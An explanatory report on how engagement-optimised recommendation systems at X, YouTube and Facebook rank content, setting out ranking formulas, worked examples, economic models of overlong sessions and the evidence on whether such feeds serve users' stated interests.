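# Engagement-optimised feeds, dating apps, free-to-play games and search: the evidence that they hold users against their stated interests

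## Engagement metrics and users' stated interests

Many online services use recommendation systems, which are software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos, dating profiles or search results, usually by predicting how each person will respond. Companies record those responses (clicks, likes, comments, viewing time, return visits) and call them engagement. Critics argue that a system built to raise engagement can keep people watching, playing or searching for longer than they want, or can give them something worse than they would choose on reflection. Defenders reply that people do not keep coming back to things that are of no use to them.

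The argument began with social media and now extends to dating apps, free-to-play games, web search and AI chatbots. Much of it depends on how these services rank items, and on how to find out what users want other than by watching what they do.

### How the ranking works

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academic and industry specialists for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a four-stage process. The software first removes items that break the platform's rules. It then gathers candidates, using a fast, crude method because the pool is so large. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Next, the software scores each candidate for this user at this moment. Finally, it adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding five posts in a row from one source.

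The scoring step matters most here, and X, formerly Twitter, offers a public example. The company released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the documentation for a May update, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. A neural network takes in the user's history and estimates, for every candidate, the probability of 15 different actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author. Others are signs of annoyance, such as muting, blocking or reporting. The software then adds the estimates up:

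score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability of the action)

Actions such as likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks and reports carry negative ones. The software corrects for repeated authors, sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top of the list.

The weights can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A more provocative post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.45 and ranks higher, although it is only a quarter as likely to be liked. X's documentation gives the formula and the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, questions whether a partial release can make the ranking clear, since it remains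 uncertain how the Grok AI model affects the ranking.

Engineers keep changing such systems, and they choose among changes with A/B tests, which show two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' behaviour. The best public account of this practice is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms. A test used to decide whether to launch a feature typically runs for one or two weeks and tracks clicks, views and some measures of quality. Teams also have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. The highest-level measures are company-wide figures such as daily users and revenue.

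So a product can drift towards longer use without anybody deciding that it should, if the company keeps each change because the test group clicked or watched slightly more. Short tests can even mislead a company about engagement itself. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula, chiefly removing those against clickbait and pages full of advertising. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

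### Why companies use engagement

Platforms rely on engagement metrics partly because every scroll produces data, whereas a survey asks a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items. Companies train models on the survey answers they have to predict the rest, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did so. One of them reported a weak correlation, typically around 0.2, between predicted and actual answers.

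Engagement also predicts whether users come back. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that groups of users kept on roughly chronological feeds for long periods spent substantially less time on the service and returned less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. In published tests from 2020, such a feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures do not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the normal feeds also used many other ranking factors and the "chronological" ones usually kept some quality filters.

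Services funded by advertising also have a financial reason to increase the time users spend on them. Moehring and colleagues note that with more time, users see more advertisements and the service collects more data for targeting them.

High engagement is not bad in itself. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that ranking by engagement often makes a better product. But retention is also a measure of behaviour, and a count of return visits would look the same if someone came back every evening out of habit.

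### What people do and what they say

A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from their behaviour. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want, for instance in a survey or by choosing a setting. Economists long treated revealed preferences as the measure of a person's welfare. That required preferences to be consistent and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. *Debiasing or regularisation*, a paper on the concept of "true preference", recounts how behavioural research from the 1980s onwards found systematic departures from both conditions.

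Recommendation systems inherited the older assumption. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, a 2026 paper on ranking systems, clicks and views over-represent fast, reactive behaviour, so a model trained on them learns mostly about that behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the platform's rules draw more engagement "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Researchers have three main ways of showing a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want.

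A platform or a researcher can show someone a single post and ask whether it was worth their time. Platform surveys usually go to a random sample, so the most active users do not dominate the results as they dominate likes and comments. An independent audit of Twitter's feed used a similar method. But the answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants reported that people often respond quite differently when asked whether a post angers them personally than when asked whether it would anger others. They also reported that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Ratings of single items may also not reflect how someone feels about a whole session, since a person can rate each of sixty short videos worth watching and still regret the hour they spent on them.

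The most useful studies change the feed as well as asking users about it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 6,488 people. Some received recommendations fitted to their actual preferences, and others received recommendations fitted to what they would ideally prefer. The "ideal" group clicked somewhat less but felt better off and more often thought their time was well spent. This is decent evidence that the two targets differ in practice, though the benefit was self-reported.

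A person who sets a thirty-minute limit on an app at breakfast and overrides it at midnight has given two contradictory instructions. Economists call such a limit a commitment device, and they speak of a self-control problem when people use something more in the moment than they would have chosen beforehand. Experiments with screen-time limits rest on this idea. A binding limit is better evidence of what people want than a survey answer because they have to give something up. But people setting a limit in the morning don't know what will happen that evening, and a limit on minutes doesn't measure whether the time was worthwhile.

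One also cannot conclude much from people who set no limit. On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control beyond following accounts. An internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, shows how much of this is inertia. Only 0.72% of users hid the number of likes when they had to switch that setting on, but 35% kept likes hidden when the setting was on by default.

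Studies of ranked feeds usually compare them with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Randomly assigning users to one or the other gives a clean estimate of how ranking affects their behaviour. It doesn't show whether users welcomed the extra time they spent on the ranked feed, since people would use a feed more if it were either better or more compulsive. The chronological feed is also not a neutral baseline, because it rewards accounts that post constantly. In the 2020 tests, it raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. When only some users switch feeds, their friends and the people who write the posts stay on the old system, so the test misses any effect of ranking on what people post.

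Normal feeds can also be compared with rankings that aren't chronological. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports a six-month experiment that used a browser extension and assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings. As the title indicates, polarisation fell and engagement did not.

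Stated preferences have weaknesses too. Some people name the documentaries they wish they watched, and others give polite answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. Their feeds contained better sources than a reference feed built for engagement. But the study excluded people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, so it describes the gap among those who have one and cannot show how common it is.

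Stated interests can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed with the articles they clicked on. The list included the category they read most for 77% of users, compared with 55 to 62% in two simulations of chance. But the overlap between the categories they listed and those they mainly read averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A reader who lists politics and sport and then clicks on a story about the weather has not acted against any wish. A mismatch between stated interests and clicks becomes evidence of a problem when people also regret the clicks or give something up to prevent them.

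### A model of the session that runs too long

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a simple mathematical model of the gap between what users engage with and what they want. They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host takes the empty bowl as a request for more and refills it, and the guest, who had hoped to stop, eats the second bowl too.

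In the model a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Two processes govern whether the user carries on. One is reflective and looks ahead; Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The other is impulsive and acts first. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self, while interest lasts.
- *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during the time an item takes.
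- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the user still has a real interest in continuing.
- *p*, the moreishness: the chance that an item pulls the user on to the next one without a deliberate decision.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the stream. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the user is done, but cannot leave until an item comes along that fails to trigger the impulse. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average. They bring no value, and each costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. Adding the phases together gives

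expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare figure is negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user does not visit at all.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and no moreishness (p = 0), the user looks at 5 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a welfare of 2.5. If the platform changes only the moreishness of its content, raising p to 5/7, the second phase lasts 2.5 items. The session grows to 7.5 items, and the time lost exactly cancels the gain. At any higher p, the user stays away. If the platform instead keeps p at 0 and raises the span q to about 0.867, the session also grows to 7.5 items, but all of them are worth having and welfare rises to 3.75.

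| Item value v | Span q | Moreishness p | Expected session (items) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | above 5/7 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| 1.5 | about 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A company that measures only session length cannot tell the two 7.5-item sessions apart, and both changes would win an A/B test. If the company can vary only moreishness, maximising engagement means raising it to the point where the user gains nothing. Slightly more would make the user quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

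In the last row of the table, the session is longer and worse for the user, although impulse plays no part. The content holds the user's interest for longer but gives less per item, like a string of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises welfare, the engagement-maximising content must be either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

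Gripping content is often better content, so moreishness is not always bad. The model allows for this by letting v rise with p. If v = 1.5 + 0.8p in the same example, welfare is highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 3.5, an improvement on 2.5. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.86, where a session lasts nearly 11 items and welfare is zero. The company and the user both gain as p rises to 0.5, but the engagement figures don't show where that point is.

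Other data can help a company identify moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that if satisfaction in surveys falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. A company can also test for it by adding a pause to the feed, because people who are still interested will carry on afterwards and people who were scrolling on impulse will leave. It can also check whether the number of visitors falls while the remaining sessions get longer.

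*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to correct the misreading by refusing to engage with what they do not want. They can steer an engagement-maximising algorithm only if they plan far enough ahead to give up tempting items now for better recommendations later. Users who do not plan that far ahead end up following the algorithm's objective. In theory, a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to register disinterest, makes steering much easier, but the low use of existing controls suggests that many people would not bother.

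The model makes platforms look better by assuming that users can predict how a visit will turn out on average and stay away if they expect it to leave them worse off. On average, users therefore can't end up worse off than they would be without the service, only worse off than they would be with a better feed. People who misjudge their own self-control, or whose use today feeds a habit tomorrow, could end up worse off than if they had no service. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to later work.

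### When the measure misses the value

Users can lose out even when they have no problem with self-control. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who always pick what they like best but are poorly served because the platform measures whether they chose something, not how much they valued it. At each visit, the platform offers two items. Popular items are mildly good for everybody, while niche items disappoint most people and delight a few. The platform can find out who those few are only by offering niche items.

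If such enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item. When a popular item is worth 1, users offered two popular items choose one about 84% of the time, so experimenting can add little to engagement and may reduce it. An alternative policy starts with one item of each type and drops the niche one if the user shows no interest. For a platform that gives substantial weight to the future, this reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total value by 53%. For a platform that cares only about the present, the figures are 10.6% and 29%.

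The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer the enthusiasts for a niche item are, the more each of them loves it. This keeps the average gain large even as it goes to fewer people, so the 53% is not an estimate for any real service. The direction of the result is more robust, because Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that did not assume the platform knows how tastes are distributed.

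### Intent, and three kinds of harm

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but goes wrong because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. A gap between what people do and what they say they want therefore does not by itself prove that a company meant to produce it, or rule it out. Advertising gives a company a reason to prefer longer sessions, and a company whose own surveys show that longer sessions leave people less satisfied can no longer claim not to know this. Researchers need internal documents and testimony, rather than satisfaction surveys and feed experiments, to establish what a company knew and chose.

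The harms also differ. *Unwanted time* is the harm in the party story, where people stay longer than they would have chosen, and the limits people set in advance are the most direct evidence of it. *Unwanted spending* arises mostly in games and subscriptions, and neither of the two models covers it. Moehring and colleagues class purchases among stated preferences but also list them among the ambiguous signals, because people buy on impulse. *A worse service* means the user gets poorer results, matches or posts than the company could have provided. Long use may be a symptom of this harm, since a person who needs six searches to find an answer generates more engagement than one who needs only one.

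## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

In 2012, YouTube changed the main target of its recommendation software from clicks to watch time because targeting clicks was producing poor recommendations. It later decided that watch time was not enough either. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, gave the company's account of both changes on its blog in 2021. Recommendations account for more viewing on YouTube than searches or channel subscriptions do, so these targets affect much of what people see.

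### From clicks to viewing time

In YouTube's early years the homepage showed everybody the same popular videos. By early 2011, when Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, the team was using machine learning to get as many clicks as possible. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, view counts rose sharply, but people often moved from one video to the next without finishing them. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that appears to show them but finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The same thing happens with the next video, so the fan has added two clicks without finding any highlights.

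In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared recommending videos based on clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. It said that from the following week, time watched would count for more than clicks. YouTube made a similar change to search results later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, but the company kept the change.

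YouTube was therefore willing to let one engagement figure drop in order to recommend better videos, but its replacement, watch time, was also commercially attractive. In another 2012 post, YouTube told video makers that people were watching over 4 billion hours a month, that households still spent several hours a day on television, and that more viewing meant more chances to earn revenue. It would now favour suggestions that lengthened the whole viewing session, including the videos that came afterwards. YouTube justified this by treating time as a sign of satisfaction: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The host in Kleinberg and colleagues' party story makes the same inference from the empty bowl of potato chips.

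### The 2016 design

Four years later, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) published details of the system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. It used one neural network to gather candidate videos and another to score them. The first learns from past data to predict which video a person will watch next, using their watch and search history, location and demographic details. The second uses hundreds of pieces of information about each candidate and the user's history with similar videos.

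The score estimates expected watch time per impression. An impression is one occasion when YouTube shows someone a video's title and thumbnail. The engineers didn't use clicks because ranking by clicks "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete", as quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016).

They estimated watch time by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, meaning the number of impressions that led to a click divided by the number that did not. In the adapted version, each click counts in proportion to how long the person then watched, while each impression without a click counts once. The odds become

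odds = total watch time / impressions without a click

If both halves of the fraction are divided by the total number of impressions, this becomes

odds = expected watch time per impression / (1 − click rate)

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) gives this derivation and puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%. The denominator is then about 0.99, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time.

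Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Many people click on video A but leave after a minute, while few click on video B but they stay for ten.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 10 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 200 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weighted odds | 100/900 = 0.11 | 200/980 = 0.20 |

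Ranking by clicks puts A first by five to one, while ranking by watch time puts B first by two to one. The approximation slightly overestimates A because its click rate is high, but not by enough to change the order.

This deals with misleading titles and thumbnails, since a video gains little from people who click and leave at once. It does not account for time that people regret. If a video C also gets 20 clicks of ten minutes each, it scores the same as B, even if most of its viewers wish afterwards that they had gone to bed. A one-minute clip that fully answers a question can also lose to a ten-minute video that answers it slowly. YouTube told video makers in 2012 that making videos longer would not necessarily help them, because people stop watching when a video drags. That tendency limits the problem but does not remove it, since a viewer may sit through nine dull minutes to get the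 answer.

YouTube's engineers worked from users' behaviour because, they wrote, "We rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* notes that they also kept adjusting the final ranking formula according to live A/B tests, which can gradually shift a formula towards longer use.

### Adding satisfaction

By April 2019 YouTube was working on a new measure called "quality watch time", although Fortune (2019) reported that the company had not yet decided how it would work. A paper by Google engineers that year described a ranking system with two groups of objectives. According to Elfrink's summary, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), one group covered engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and the other covered satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The paper shows that YouTube was balancing the two, but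 it did not give the exact formula for combining them, and without that nobody outside the company can tell which usually counted for more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, nevertheless takes the paper as evidence that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

In a 2021 post explaining why watch time was not enough, Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube therefore measures "valued watch time". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

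In the example above, suppose viewers would give high ratings to 90% of the minutes spent on A, 80% of those spent on B and 30% of those spent on C. That makes 90 valued minutes for A, 160 for B and 60 for C. Video C now comes last, even though people spend twice as long on it as on A.

How well this works depends on how generously viewers rate videos and how accurately the model predicts their ratings. Cunningham and colleagues' workshop participants found that people give high ratings generously. If YouTube's viewers do the same, a four-star threshold is easy to pass. YouTube's post gives no accuracy figure for its prediction model. Ratings of single videos also can't show that a whole session ran too long.

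YouTube reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. This result counts against a simple conflict between engagement and quality, as does Facebook's two-year test of quality terms. Both results come from the companies themselves, and neither covers videos that people are content to watch until they notice how much time has passed.

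YouTube's current help pages list two goals for the recommendation system: to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The company groups the evidence about each video into appeal (whether people choose it), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoy it). In an interview published in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, the senior director responsible for growth and discovery, said that no single metric was a good indicator of value and that YouTube did not want to assume all time was valuable. He said the weight given to each metric varies by person and moment. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone. PPC Land points out that another YouTube employee conducted the interview and that Beaupré gave no supporting data. YouTube's stated aim has clearly changed since 2012, but it remains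 unknown how much the surveys affect what people are typically recommended.

### The videos people regretted

To collect evidence from outside YouTube, Mozilla asked people to install a browser extension for reporting any video they regretted watching, and deliberately left "regret" undefined. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. The reports included misinformation, violence, hate speech, scams and sexualised parodies of children's cartoons.

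The 71% of reported videos that came from recommendations, a figure Mozilla highlighted, is about the share one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than the rest, since YouTube had already said that recommendations drove at least 70% of watch time. Report rates are a better comparison because they account for how many videos people watched. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations, against 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached through search. That is a real difference, although people who search have at least asked for something like what they get.

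Both rates are low, at around one video in a thousand. Mozilla acknowledged that its volunteers might not resemble other users and that many things could affect whether somebody filed a report. People who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations may be unusually annoyed by them or alert to them. But most people who regret a video probably just close it, which would make the true rate higher.

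The reports mostly concern unpleasant or misleading content, so they are better evidence of a worse service than of people watching for longer than they want. Someone who watches harmless football clips for three hours, and wishes they had stopped after one hour, may have no particular video to report.

### Do the buttons work?

YouTube's controls include a dislike button, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and an option to remove a video from one's watch history. In 2022 Mozilla tested all four in a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers. Its extension added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. For some volunteers, pressing it sent YouTube one of the four signals. For a control group it did nothing, though they couldn't tell. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 people rejected at least one video, and that research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of a rejected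 video and a later recommendation. A recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, and Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) gives the underlying rates.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
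|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | n/a |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates cover only pairs that Mozilla considered high-risk, so they do not mean that 39% of all recommendations were bad. The comparison between groups is much stronger evidence than the 2021 reports because Mozilla randomly assigned the signal each volunteer sent. The participants were volunteers, though, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The accompanying survey had no random comparison. At least a third of its 2,757 respondents said the controls had not changed their recommendations, but Gizmodo notes that Mozilla acknowledged the sample was not representative.

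YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement carried by 9to5Google, it added that Mozilla's report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". The first objection is reasonable. A person who rejects one cookery video may not want to lose them all, and Mozilla itself conceded that one click should not necessarily suppress a topic for good. Some participants may also have kept watching similar videos, which would have given YouTube a reason to recommend more. But the "Not interested" button prevents only about one unwanted recommendation in nine, which makes it a poor way for users to correct what they are shown.

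A study with simulated users found more favourable results. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic. Each account then repeatedly used a single method to try to get rid of the topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods significantly affected the recommendations beside a video that was already playing.

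The two results are compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and never clicked out of curiosity, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they normally would. The button seems to work on one page, the homepage, for someone who uses it persistently enough. Similarly, in Shirali's model, only users who plan ahead can steer the algorithm. But in Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

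### Rabbit holes and extreme channels

The best-known accusation against YouTube is that it gradually leads people from ordinary videos to extreme ones because extreme videos keep them watching. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues set out the reasons for concern in a 2021 report published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. They pointed out that YouTube has an advertising motive for keeping people watching, that channels with somewhat radical views are closely linked to one another, and that guests on these channels may introduce viewers to white supremacy or conspiracy theories.

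Recommendations follow what people watch. In Liu and colleagues' test, watching videos on a topic brought more videos on that topic to the homepage, though they never made up more than half of the recommendations there. The rabbit-hole claim is that the software also moves people towards extreme material they would not otherwise have chosen.

Studies of real viewers give little support to the claim that YouTube's recommendations draw people into extremism. In a 2023 analysis, Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extremist channels were mostly people who already held strong racial or gender resentments. These viewers often arrived through subscriptions or links on other websites, and people who did not subscribe to such channels rarely saw them recommended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, using browsing records from 2016 to 2019, found no systematic evidence that recommendations caused people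 to watch far-right videos. A study published by Brookings also found that recommendations did not lead the great majority of users down extremist rabbit holes, though they slightly narrowed the range of political views.

Another group of researchers separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own choices by training bots on real people's viewing histories, using browsing data from October 2021 to December 2022. The bots all watched the same videos at first, so YouTube had the same information about each. Some then watched what the real person had gone on to watch, while others followed the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for people who had watched a lot of it.

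YouTube began demoting what it calls borderline content in 2019. Goodrow reports that in the United States this cut viewing of such videos through recommendations to people not subscribed to the channel by 70%. Studies using later data therefore cannot show how the earlier system behaved. Averages can also hide rare cases, such as the 13-year-old boy in Mozilla's 2021 report whose mother partly blamed recommendations for his recruitment by the far right.

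These findings do much less to weaken the claim that YouTube takes up more of people's time than they want. Showing that the software radicalises people requires showing that it changed what they watched, and viewers who came through a subscription had already chosen the channel. But people can watch for longer than they want without changing subject. Someone can subscribe to a woodworking channel, open it on purpose and still be watching woodworking at two in the morning because another good video kept appearing. Records of where viewers came from don't show when they had meant to stop, so they neither refute nor support the claim about time.

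### Shorts, autoplay and time limits

Shorts are brief vertical videos that viewers swipe through one after another, as on TikTok. YouTube personalises the feed by predicting what each person will want next. Beaupré attributed the format's popularity to decision fatigue, saying that people feel overwhelmed by choice and that a feed they can swipe "eases the burden of decisionmaking". That may help a tired viewer, but it is also close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and could make Shorts hard to stop watching as well as pleasant to start.

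Beaupré also said that YouTube follows its audience, and that it recommends longer videos on televisions, for example, because people want them there. PPC Land compares this with its December 2025 report that YouTube had given Shorts more room in the home feed and longer videos less. Outsiders cannot tell whether demand led to the new layout or the layout created the demand. In June 2026 YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, which removed one quick way to express annoyance.

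Autoplay removes a decision from longer videos too, since the next one starts a few seconds after the last ends unless the viewer stops it. Design features like this were at issue in the Los Angeles case whose verdict included YouTube. Viewers can turn off and delete their watch history to get a homepage without recommended videos, and in October 2025 YouTube added an optional daily time limit for Shorts. When the time runs out, the feed pauses, but an adult can dismiss the message and keep scrolling. The limit is therefore a weak commitment device, but it could provide useful evidence, since YouTube can count how often people override it.

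## Facebook and Instagram: interaction scores, internal tests and a jury verdict

In January 2018, six years after YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained many leaked internal documents, he said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Facebook's researchers soon warned that the new target rewarded anger and argument. Because of those leaks and several trials in 2026, outsiders know more about what Meta, Facebook's parent company, measured and chose than they know about YouTube.

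### Points for likes, comments and reshares

The new target was a points system. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (Cho, 2022) quotes the values the Journal published. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people involved were connected, for example as friends or members of the same group.

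Facebook had more than one reason for the change. Research, some of it by the company's own staff, had linked talking with friends to better well-being than passive scrolling. But Cho also describes the redesign as a response to falling engagement, and the Journal's documents show that staff worried during 2017 that people were commenting and posting less. Facebook was willing to give up some viewing time, and Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

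CNN reports that staff put together the first version of the weights in just over a month so that it would be ready by the end of 2017. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the change and that the company had tested various versions. She also said it was not a "sea change", because the earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares.

An invented example shows what the weights could do. Suppose one post is a photograph of a neighbour's new garden and another is a complaint about parking that starts a quarrel. Facebook expects the responses below if it shows each post to 1,000 people.

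| Response | Points each | Garden photo: number | Garden photo: points | Parking quarrel: number | Parking quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 150 | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| "Love" or "angry" reaction | 5 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 12 | 360 |
| Total | | 162 | 260 | 54 | 510 |

The garden photo draws three times as many responses but gets about half the score. It is fair to count a long comment for more than a like because it takes more effort, but people also write long comments when they are furious. The real ranking was much more complicated than this sum. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, mentions over 10,000 variables.

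### What Facebook's staff reported

Publishers complained first. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive in 2018 that divisive posts were doing unusually well. His example, according to the Journal, was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because it depended on Facebook for its audience, but Facebook's researchers reached similar conclusions. They noted in internal memos that misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

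European political parties also told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. This is the party's own account, and parties also post attacks for other reasons. If it is right, the points system changed what parties posted as well as the order in which users saw posts.

Facebook staff also disagreed about the angry reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and that an employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The Hill's *Facebook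 formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* notes that Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. Because of the extra weight, doing so helped spread those posts.

Facebook lowered the weights in stages, starting in 2018, when it cut the angry reaction to the value of four likes. In 2019 it dropped a proposal for a further cut at the last moment, because staff did not want to treat one emotion differently from the others. In 2020 it reduced all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, told the Washington Post that people will find ways to exploit any such system and that the company had a team working to limit this.

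The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the original weights. It argues that a less common emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a like, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger. It is a weaker answer to the data scientists, who were concerned about which posts gained from angry reactions, because even a small share of all reactions can determine how widely Facebook shows the posts that attract most of the angry ones.

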